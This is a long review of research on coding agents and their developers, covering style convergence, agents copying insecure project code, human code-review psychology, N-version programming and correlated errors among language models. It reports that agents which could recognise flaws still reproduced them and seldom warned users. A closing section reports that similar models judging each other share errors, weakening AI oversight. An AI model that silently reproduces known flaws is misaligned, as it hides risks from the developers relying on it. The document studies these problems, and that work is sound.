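Two AI models also judged which solution was closer to the experts'. In the version the study breaks down, the agent with notes won 50% of comparisons on the logic of the code and lost 25%, with the rest tied. On code style, it won 27% and lost 38%. The agent seems to have picked up design habits from the notes better than surface form. One likely reason is that the agent without notes could already copy names and layout from the surrounding files. The result is only suggestive, because the study used seven tasks from one project and one version of the method mostly made things worse.

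A larger test supports this for project rules in general. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that collects a project's written and unwritten rules and checks them against its code and, when necessary, its history. Across 121 tasks and three models, compliance with the rules was 7% to 11% higher than for agents without this guidance. The share of working solutions also rose, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

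These methods learn from a project, which may have many contributors. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) tried to learn from individuals, using 206 recorded sessions between 13 developers and their agents. For each developer, a model turned about 80% of the sessions into a short list of preferences, keeping only those supported by at least two sessions. An agent then attempted the developer's remaining tasks. A second model played the developer and requested anything still missing, and a third scored the outcome out of 100. The table shows the averages over five random splits of the sessions.

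| Preferences given to the agent | Score | Tasks needing a follow-up request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's | 67.75 | 27.6% |
| Pooled from all developers | 68.38 | 30.0% |

Only the pooled preferences improved the score by a statistically significant amount. A developer's own preferences were no more useful than a stranger's, and they did not reduce the need for follow-up requests.

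The exception was 12 tasks for which the developer had at least six related past sessions. On these tasks, using the developer's own preferences raised the score by 10.2 points over using none and by 8.9 over using another developer's. Someone who spends months on one codebase is more like this group than like the average participant, although 12 tasks from one division of the data are weak evidence. The study also scored how well the agent completed the task, not how closely its code resembled the developer's. About four fifths of the preferences concerned workflow, follow-up or communication, so an agent could adapt to them without changing how its code looks.

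Agents can also propose changes to their own instructions. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran Claude Code on 30 reported issues from open-source projects. After each session, the agent reviewed its work and proposed improvements for a person to approve. It made 125 proposals in all. Treude and Baltes tested 12 changes, 11 of them from these proposals, by comparing later sessions with and without each change.

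In seven of the tests, the problem the change was meant to solve came up often enough to judge the result. Two changes eliminated the unwanted action, one reduced it and four made no difference. One success was a note naming the project's own test program. In all five sessions without the note, the agent first tried a program that wasn't installed, and it never did so with the note. Another note, an incomplete list of known test failures, was followed by extra checking in four of five sessions on an unrelated task, while no session without the note had extra checking. Changes like these may make an agent easier to work with, but they have little to do with whether its code resembles the developer's.

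### How the developer moves toward the agent

A developer can take on an agent's style without deciding to. If they accept a function that the agent named `get_invoice`, they have to use that name whenever they call it. When they need a similar function, they may copy the agent's and change a few words, or ask the agent for a draft and edit it. In each case, the code they submit as their own keeps some of the agent's style. After enough repetition, they might write that way without the agent.

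Most of the evidence for this direction comes from changes in naming across public code. Xu and colleagues analysed 22,074 GitHub projects linked to scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake case (words separated by underscores, as in `get_invoice`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The models they tested also tended to use snake case and longer names. But some of these trends began before AI coding tools became common, and fewer naming patterns changed clearly in C and C++ than in Python.

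In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) studied a broader set of projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust. They described each project by 27 naming features, nine each for the names of functions, parameters and variables. The features included average length, number of words and the share of names in snake case or camel case (`getInvoice`).

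The first comparison was between projects created in September 2025 with at least one commit message that mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek, and projects from the same month with none. Function names in Python averaged 15.99 characters in projects with such a mention and 13.69 in those without. In Rust, the averages were 16.5 and 12.7. Names were longer in all six languages, but projects that mentioned an AI tool made more use of each language's usual naming format rather than moving towards a universal one. In Python, 80.2% of function names were in snake case in these projects, against 73.2% in the others. In TypeScript, 74.4% were in camel case, against 60.9%.

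Tamura and Tsugawa then measured how much projects differed. They placed each project in a 27-dimensional space, with one dimension for each feature, and calculated the average distance between projects created in the same quarter. For Python, that distance fell 19.7%, from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025. The most recent projects in the other five languages had also become more alike, though at different times and by different amounts.

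Groups of collaborators still differed from one another. In every language except Rust, projects used more similar names when their owners had worked on the same project than when they were connected only through other people. This held even for the newest projects. Shared models may be making code more uniform overall while teams keep their own habits, as we would expect if agents copy the code around them.

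Both GitHub studies are observational, so neither can show that AI tools caused the changes. Developers may mention an AI tool in a commit message without having used it to write the code, and many use such tools without mentioning them. Formatting tools, new style guides or a different mix of projects could also make names more alike.

Even if AI caused the whole change, the developers' own habits may have stayed the same, with agents simply writing more of the code. To find out whether habits changed, researchers would have to compare code that the same developers wrote without help before and after months of working with an agent. Neither study did this, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular pair of developer and agent.

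### Copying safeguards and their absence

Names are the best-measured part of style convergence, and experiments have also measured some of agents' design habits. Assumptions about what can go wrong are harder to observe. The nearest evidence comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents that copy a project's code also leave out the safety checks it lacks.

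Researchers removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked an agent to write it again. They kept the task the same but varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. They counted a solution as secure if the program built successfully and an input known to trigger the flaw no longer did. Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

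Asking the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for all five, to as much as 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it. So telling an agent to match the existing code, as many developers do, can also make it reproduce their old mistakes.

The effect was much smaller in web applications, where the existing programs were only examples that the agent didn't need. Compared with no examples, insecure examples lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. These tests covered seven kinds of weakness, including missing authorization, the flaw in the invoice function. When the examples contained only one kind of weakness, the agents mainly reproduced that kind. But this effect was largest for three kinds other than missing authorization, so the study gives only limited support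 for the idea that an agent will copy a missing ownership check.

Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents about their insecure C and C++ solutions. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation whether the code contained bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The agents could usually recognise the flaw, but had followed the project's code anyway. Similar code is therefore poor evidence of similar knowledge, and a developer who has adopted an agent's names does not necessarily miss the same flaws. Across all five agents, only 0% to 11.8% of insecure solutions came with a warning about the flaw.

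## How familiar-looking code affects review

An agent's code can match the developer's in names and structure and still lack a safety check. The match may also make the developer a worse reviewer, since writers commonly find that they overlook mistakes in their own drafts that a stranger spots at once. Psychologists have tested this with essays and arguments, and the results are mixed.

### Proofreading one's own text

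In two experiments, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. They later looked for errors, such as "like" in place of "life", in one of three kinds of text: their own essay, a stranger's essay they had never seen, or a stranger's essay they had already read in an error-free version.

Students who proofread 20 minutes after writing caught fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But they caught more errors in a stranger's essay if they had read an error-free copy first. In a second experiment, the students waited two weeks before proofreading, and the researchers concluded that people probably miss errors in their own text because they know it extremely well, rather than because they wrote it.

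A later experiment found that people were better at correcting errors in their own writing than in somebody else's. A computer program replaced small grammatical words in both kinds of passage with other real words, which a spelling checker would have difficulty flagging. The results favoured the idea that an inserted error stands out against wording the writer knows, over the possibility that writers might skim their own text because they can predict it. They also suggested that a large change of typeface, which makes one's own writing look less familiar, could make such errors stand out less.

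The second set-up is closer to reviewing an agent's work, because the reviewer is looking for someone else's mistake in material that feels like their own. The two studies used different errors and comparisons, so neither refutes the other.

Experiments with repeated reading also mostly show that familiarity helps people find errors. In *Proofreading familiar text*, readers found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. The paper's explanation is that familiar text takes less effort to process, which leaves more capacity for checking. In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead had people read the same passage four or five times and cross out misspellings, which were new each time. Reading became faster, while detection stayed level or improved. *Processing changes across reading encounters* extended the result to real words that did not fit the sentence.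 Readers noticed these more easily in familiar passages and kept noticing them over several readings.

Results are less consistent when people search for single letters. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people looked for a target letter in an essay they had written and in a stranger's, and they missed fewer in their own. But in another study, people who searched sentences they had rehearsed and verses such as nursery rhymes became worse at finding letters in the words that carry the meaning. Few texts are as familiar as a nursery rhyme, so this fits the idea that extreme familiarity makes people miss more.

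All these experiments varied how well people knew particular words on a page. A developer who opens a new function from an agent has never seen that text before and knows only its manner. The nearest thing to a text already known is a close copy of an earlier function, which agents often produce because they follow nearby code. Suppose that every lookup in the billing service had so far included an ownership check, like this one:

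```
def get_receipt(number):
    require_login()
    return receipts.find(number=number, owner=current_user)
```

If the agent then writes `get_invoice` without the last condition, the new function departs from a pattern the developer knows. The developer is in a similar position to the student who has read a clean copy of the essay, and the proofreading results suggest that familiarity would help the developer notice the missing condition.

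The invoice function in the previous section lacks an ownership check because the agent copied it faithfully from `get_price_list`, which doesn't need one. A developer who knew `get_price_list` by heart would see nothing odd in the wording of the copy. The proofreading experiments offer little guidance here, because their errors were visible as wrong letters or words.

### Judging one's own argument

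Reviewing code also involves judging whether its reasoning holds. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge their own reasoning less critically than the same reasoning from someone else. They gave 237 people recruited online five short logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote an explanation.

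Immediately afterwards, the participants saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and a different answer and explanation, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or switch. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each person's own answer and explanation as the other participant's. The reminder instead showed an answer the person had never given, which was a common wrong answer if they had been right and the right answer if they had been wrong.

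About half of the participants (53%) said afterwards that they had noticed a swap, and the researchers excluded their results. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument when it was presented as a stranger's. They rejected wrong arguments more often (66%) than right ones (41%), so they were not simply hostile to strangers.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added an initial step in which participants gave a quick answer to each problem. They then wrote a justification and could change their answer. This showed how strictly they judged their reasoning while they still knew it was theirs. In the table, d′ is calculated by treating a wrong answer as a defect and rejecting it as a catch.

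| What participants judged | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own argument, presented as a stranger's (experiment 1) | 66% | 41% | 0.6 |
| Own argument, presented as a stranger's (experiment 2) | 69% | 43% | 0.7 |
| Own quick answer, while justifying it (experiment 2) | 20% | 24% | −0.1 |

The last two rows describe the same people on the same problem. When defending their own answers, they seldom changed them and were no more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. When the argument seemed to be a stranger's, they were stricter and could tell good arguments from bad ones to some degree. The d′ values are rough because they pool participants, with fewer than 110 per experiment.

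Besides changing the name on the argument, the swap made participants believe they had given a different answer, so they were reading an argument against their supposed position. Either the stranger's name or the disagreement could have made them stricter. Trouche and colleagues expected disagreement to matter because earlier research had found that people check an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, even when someone else wrote it. The study also excluded participants who spotted the swap. Those who had answered correctly were more likely to spot it, so the remaining group contained a larger share of people who had got the problem wrong.

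Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment, which separated the effect of the source from that of disagreement. People received equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they rated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber still expect people to put more effort into understanding a speaker they respect, but for a given amount of effort, they expect people to reach much the same verdict whoever is speaking.

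Whether a developer agrees with the code's purpose may therefore affect their review more than who wrote it. The developer knows that the agent wrote the code, but they chose the task, perhaps approved a plan, and may have written the rules the agent followed. They already agree with what the diff sets out to do before they read it. If that is enough to make them review the code less carefully, the effect should appear in the first week with an agent, whatever the code's style. Months of shared work would make it worse only if the developer came to agree with the agent's plans more readily, or to think of its code as their own.

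### Expectation, ease and ownership

The experiments on essays and arguments suggest different reasons why reviewers might go easier on code written in their own style. These reasons would lead to different mistakes, so they are worth considering separately.

A reviewer may read what they expect to see. In proofreading experiments, people caught errors more reliably in words that were hard to predict from the context than in easily predicted ones, even when their only instruction was to look for errors. Code in the developer's own style is highly predictable, so a reviewer might glance at the start of a loop and fill in the rest from memory. This would hide slips like the booking error described earlier, a `<=` in place of `<`. A reviewer might even "see" a missing ownership check if their own lookups always contain one.

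If reviewers miss errors because they see what they expect, the misses should cluster where code departs slightly from their habits. The experiments on foreign errors and repeated reading suggest instead that such departures stand out. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how fast the person reads and how small the departure is, and we can't determine that for code from experiments on prose.

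Reviewers may also take ease of reading as a sign that nothing is wrong. Code with familiar names and layout is easy to follow, so a reviewer could read every character correctly and still be less suspicious of it. This should apply to both sound and defective code, lowering the false alarm rate and the catch rate while leaving d′, the reviewer's ability to tell the two apart, about the same. The effect should also appear with any tidy code, including code written by a stranger.

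How easy code is to read would be a poor guide to its quality. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by human developers with the output of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code was more complex and had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. A reviewer who checked simple code less carefully would therefore have been less careful where serious vulnerabilities were more common. However, the study compared the safety of the code and involved no reviewers.

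It is less certain that ease makes people careless. The repeated-reading experiments were a fair test of this, and readers became more fluent without missing more errors. If ease did cause harm, making text harder to read might help. Some researchers have tried deliberately awkward typefaces, on the theory that extra effort improves learning, but The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which they led to little improvement. Learning is a different task from finding errors, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that ease makes people careless. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that an unfamiliar code style would improve a review just by being harder to read.

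A sense of ownership would depend on whose work the reviewer feels the code is. A developer might go easy on a function in an unfamiliar style because they planned it, and be strict with a colleague's function even though it matches their own style. If the pattern in the logic problems held for code, ownership would make reviewers more likely to approve code and less able to tell good code from bad. Style convergence would matter here only if it made the agent's work feel like the developer's own. Reformatting the code would then help little, but a convincing reminder that someone else wrote it might help more.

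### Reviewers who know the code and its author

Familiarity helps in code review because a reviewer has to understand a change before they can find what is wrong with it. Some defects are visible only to someone who knows how distant parts of the program fit together. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research in which reviewers with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, were better at finding defects spread across the code. The same research found that large and complex changes made reviews worse.

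This supports an argument for style convergence. A reviewer who doesn't have to work out an unfamiliar naming scheme or layout may have more attention left for the logic. The resource explanation in *Proofreading familiar text* is similar. But the evidence on working memory comes from comparing people with larger and smaller capacities, so it does not show that a familiar style frees enough of anyone's capacity to matter.

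The best evidence from real reviews comes from *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021), a study of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, whose developers review one another's changes. From 404,878 review requests made between 2011 and 2019, the study identified 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. It also traced security defects discovered later to 374 reviews in which developers had missed them.

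Medical researchers call this a case-control study. It can show how successful reviews differ from unsuccessful ones, but it can't give a catch rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and by different methods.

The kind of defect made a great difference.

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
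| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty calculation, for example of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Faulty checking of input | 9 | 72 |

Paul and colleagues observe that reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines and to miss those that required running the code or understanding more of the program. The missing ownership check in the invoice function is an access control flaw, a kind that human reviewers in this study mostly missed before coding agents existed. Some of the difference may come from the method. The researchers found the successful reviews by searching comments for security terms, and reviewers may discuss some flaws in more recognisable words than others.

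Paul and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to find which features of a review were associated with catching the defect. Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews had better odds of catching it (odds ratio 1.83, where 1 would mean no association). Each earlier review between the reviewer and the author was associated with about 1% higher odds. Paul and colleagues suggest that developers who regularly review each other's code learn each other's weaknesses and so know where to look.

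Knowing an agent's weaknesses is different from sharing its style. A developer can know that an agent tends to forget ownership checks even if its code looks nothing like theirs, and the code can look like theirs before they know anything about the agent's failings. Months with one agent may bring both kinds of familiarity, but only knowing its weaknesses gives the reviewer something specific to look for. That knowledge may go out of date when the company replaces the agent's model.

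In the same model, reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch the defect, with odds about 1% lower for each additional review. Paul and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including fatigue, less time for each review and a lack of specific security skill. A developer who reviews an agent's work every day adds to both their reviews with that author and their reviews overall, so on these figures the two effects would roughly cancel. This is only a rough estimate, because the published ratios are rounded, the model allowed some relationships to be nonlinear, and a developer checking an agent is in a different position from human colleagues reviewing each other.

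In the same study, reviewers were slightly more likely to catch defects in files with a more complex structure. This is consistent with the idea that easy code makes reviewers less attentive, but reviewers may also have expected more defects in complicated files. The share of a file's lines that a developer had written made no significant difference, so the study does not support the idea that ownership affects review.

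All this evidence comes from project records, so other differences between reviewers could explain some of the associations. For example, a developer who often reviews a file may also be the person most qualified to review it. Paul and colleagues still recommend encouraging lasting review relationships, which is hard to combine with rotating reviewers to keep their judgement independent.

### Labels, presentation and the missing experiment

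An experiment can separate the look of code from its quality by presenting the same change differently to different reviewers. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) varied the supposed author in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*. In a brain scanner, 37 computer science students reviewed 60 small pull requests from real projects, with 25 seconds to accept or reject each one. A picture identified the supposed author as a man, a woman or an automated bug-repair tool. The researchers showed each pull request to two groups of students, with a different supposed author for each group.

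Students accepted 78.0% of the changes labeled as a machine's, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's. The differences across the three labels were statistically significant but small. The gap between the machine and the man was 1.7 percentage points, which chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. Students were much more willing to acknowledge a bias against machines than one related to gender, although the acceptance rate for the woman's label differed most from the other two.

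The experiment provides little evidence about whether labels affect how well reviewers catch defects. It recorded approvals and timing, but not how many defects reviewers caught. The students had too little time to run anything, and the typical change was under three lines long. The "machine" was a repair tool from 2020, and students may have viewed it quite differently from an agent they had worked with for months.

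Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, used eye tracking and likewise found that people reviewed patches differently depending on where they thought the patches came from. Their participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool, so a machine label does not always provoke distrust. Earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite suggests the variation is partly due to experience, since inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less accepting of them.

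A label that signals danger may affect reviewers more than one that names an author. In the Chromium OS reviews, the odds of catching a security defect were about four and a half times as high when the change was a bug fix. Paul and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers were more careful with bug fixes, although the defects in those changes may also have been easier to see.

Experiments on how code is presented come closer to what a test of style would need, because they count the defects reviewers find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with two planted defects, and the researchers varied which of the two affected files came first. One defect involved an unusual input (a corner case), and the other was a missing `break` statement. About half of the participants found each. File position clearly affected whether people found the corner-case defect, but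 its effect on finding the missing `break` was not significant. Roughly three quarters of participants thought the position had made no difference to them.

If reviewers can't tell that the order of files has affected them, their impressions of how a familiar style affects them are also unlikely to be reliable. A developer who says they check the agent's code as strictly as ever may be right, but their word is poor evidence. Presentation can also affect how well people review some code but not other code. In an experiment described in the literature review, people who saw the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests than other reviewers did, and the same proportion in the main code.

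No experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers find more or fewer defects in code that matches their own style. There also appears to be no experiment that labels the same code as either a person's or a modern coding agent's and measures both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Claims that people review code in their own style better or worse are therefore conjectures based on other tasks.

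To test how familiar style affects review, researchers could use samples of two developers' past code to write a set of new functions in each person's style, with identical logic and with defects in half of them. Each developer would review some functions in their own style and some in the other's. Each style would be familiar to one developer and foreign to the other, so the comparison would not be distorted if one style were easier to read. Half of the functions in each style could be labeled as modeled on the reviewer's own earlier work, to separate the effect of a sense of ownership from the effect of familiarity.

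| Effect of familiar-looking code | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads what they expect | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Reviewer takes ease as a sign of correctness | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Reviewer treats the code as their own | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Familiar style frees attention for the logic | Rises | Little change, or falls | Rises |

The researchers would also have to plant more than one kind of defect. Small departures from the developer's habits would test whether familiarity makes mistakes harder or easier to notice. Code that follows those habits exactly but in the wrong place, like the invoice function, would test whether developers use the attention they save on reading to think about the requirements.

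The main obstacle is the size of the study needed. By a simple calculation, it would need about 385 judgements of defective functions in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. With 40 developers, each person would review about ten defective functions and ten sound ones in each style, or 40 functions in all. This would take each developer between four and seven hours at the six to eleven minutes per task recorded in the experiment with planted errors. The result would still describe a style match created by researchers rather than one that developed over months of work.

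## Errors that the developer and the agent both overlook

A developer who reads every line carefully can still approve `get_invoice` if they share the agent's assumption that a login check is enough. This can happen with code in any style, as long as the agent makes mistakes on the kinds of task where the developer's own judgement is weak.

### Why averages hide shared errors

Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its changes and the developer misses 40% of errors on an average task. Multiplying these figures gives the share of changes that get through with an error, 4%, only if the developer's misses are unrelated to where the agent goes wrong.

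To allow for a connection, sort the tasks into types. For tasks of type x, let a(x) be the agent's error rate and m(x) the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. An error then escapes in a fraction a(x)m(x) of the changes of that type. If E[ ] stands for the average over all changes, so that common types count for more, the share of all changes that escape with an error is

E[a(x)m(x)] = E[a]E[m] + Cov(a, m)

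To derive this, write a(x) as its average plus a deviation u(x), and m(x) as its average plus a deviation v(x). Multiplying them gives four terms:

a(x)m(x) = E[a]E[m] + E[a]v(x) + E[m]u(x) + u(x)v(x)

Deviations from an average always average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish. This leaves the product of the averages plus the average of u(x)v(x), which is the covariance of a and m. The covariance is positive when the reviewer misses more than usual on the types where the agent errs more than usual, and negative when the reviewer misses less than usual there.

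Suppose half of the changes to the billing service affect how pages look and half affect who may see which records. The agent makes an error in 2% of the display changes and 18% of the access changes, or 10% overall. In 1,000 changes, it makes 10 display errors and 90 access errors. For each of the three reviewers in the table, the miss rates for the two types average 40%.

| Reviewer | Display errors missed | Access errors missed | Covariance | Escaped errors per 1,000 changes | Catch rate |
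|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the agent is weak | 20% | 60% | +0.016 | 56 | 44% |
| Equally good at both | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Strong where the agent is weak | 60% | 20% | −0.016 | 24 | 76% |

The reviewer who shares the agent's weakness lets through 5.6% of changes with an error, while the reviewer with the opposite weakness lets through 2.4%. The two have the same average skill across error types, but nine in ten of the agent's errors are access errors, so skill at spotting those matters nine times as much as skill at spotting the others.

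Working with one agent for months could move a developer towards the first row if they adopt the agent's assumptions about access, or towards the last row if they learn that it tends to forget ownership checks. Paul and colleagues suggested that the second effect occurs when Chromium OS developers get to know each other's weaknesses. We can't tell from the formula which is more likely.

The formula also shows a limitation of experiments with planted errors. It is exact when m(x) describes the agent's own errors, but these experiments measure how often people miss errors that researchers chose. If researchers plant access errors by leaving out login checks, but the agent actually leaves out ownership checks, the measured miss rate could be far too low.

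### Independently written programs

Engineers ran into this problem decades before coding agents, when they tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, the versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together only once in a million uses.

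Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic, even if the teams never exchange a word. They used θ(x) for the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. The chance that two randomly chosen versions both fail on a random input is then

E[θ(x)²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Both programmers come from the same population, so the earlier formula has the same function in both places. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which is never negative. The two versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, one version's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

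Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) illustrate the size of the effect in *Modelling software design diversity* with a made-up program that has five possible inputs. One input accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A random version fails in 0.58% of uses, so if versions failed independently, two would fail together in about 0.003%. They actually fail together in 0.37%, more than a hundred times as often, because nearly all failures come from two rare inputs that most programmers get wrong. Adding a second version therefore prevents only about a third of the program's failures.

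Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work in different ways, such as using different programming languages or testing methods. An input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other, so each team has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. If the covariance is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

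*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to checking a program instead of writing it, which is closer to an audit. It models two checks, each with its own chance of missing each possible fault. If the same faults are hard for both, the two checks together miss more faults than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. Littlewood and colleagues thought negative covariance was more realistic between two checks than between two programs, since a team can deliberately choose a second check that is good at finding what the first one misses.

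Repeating a check always gives diminishing returns, unless it finds every fault equally easily, because the faults that survive the first round are mostly those the check is bad at finding. Coding agents usually run tests before the developer sees the code, so a developer who runs the same tests again learns almost nothing. A different check, such as asking who is allowed to see an invoice, may find faults that the tests miss.

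### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, gave them 15 examples with correct answers for debugging, and required each finished program to pass 200 random tests, a different set for every program.

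The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

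About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Faults that did not make programs fail together included ordinary slips, such as writing `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`. The shared faults were generally more obscure. For example, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, but they remembered only that zero degrees means a straight line and forgot that 180 degrees does too. The missing ownership check in the invoice function is similar because the programmer handled one possibility and never thought of the other.

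Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the shared faults, and both may be right. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also remove slips more effectively than misconceptions, so that the misconceptions people share make up more of the faults that remain. Common teaching is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities. Experience did not protect people either, since the program by the student with the most professional experience of such systems shared several faults with other programs.

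The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not followed the method properly. They objected that the programming was casual classroom work, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. In an experiment with six programs, each written in a different language, Avizienis and a colleague had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults detected before the programs were accepted.

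In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in the other experiments that had published one. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures, and had never tested for independence. In their own experiment, some of the 27 programs had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They also thought the critics' 64-page specification had dictated so much of the design that the critics' six programs could hardly differ.

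The reply gives Knight and Leveson's side and quotes their critics only briefly. But it reports that a NASA-led group, including one of the critics, ran the same kind of test on 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own and reached the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson seem to have been right on the narrow question of independence.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written versions of a program, a single version failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, whereas a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Shared errors therefore removed much of the benefit expected in theory but left a large one, and the researchers never concluded that extra versions were useless. Similarly, we should expect a developer who shares some of an agent's blind spots to stop many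 errors, though fewer than their general skill would suggest.

The experiment involved no reviewers, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. A reviewer, unlike a second programmer, sees the first programmer's solution, which may draw attention to a difficult case or make it easier to overlook. Even so, people who worked separately, some of them 3,000 miles apart, made mistakes in the same places. A developer and an agent may likewise share errors from the start, before either has adapted to the other.

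### Errors that language models share

Writing a program several times is expensive, so N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with the idea again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. Developers rely on a similar idea when they ask another model to review an agent's code. They learn less from the review if the two models make the same mistakes.

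Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models will mostly agree by both being right. On questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

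Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they erred independently. If the two models above agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, one of the larger Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%.

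The researchers also compared 130 models in five bands of accuracy, looking only at pairs from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. In the other, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models will agree on the right answer even when the key marks it as wrong.

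Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors inflate a judge's marks. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model, so each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked down their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A developer checking a capable agent could make both mistakes, by approving errors they would have made themselves and rejecting sound code they don't understand.

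More recent models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of human forecasters in earlier research. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. On these questions, asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one.

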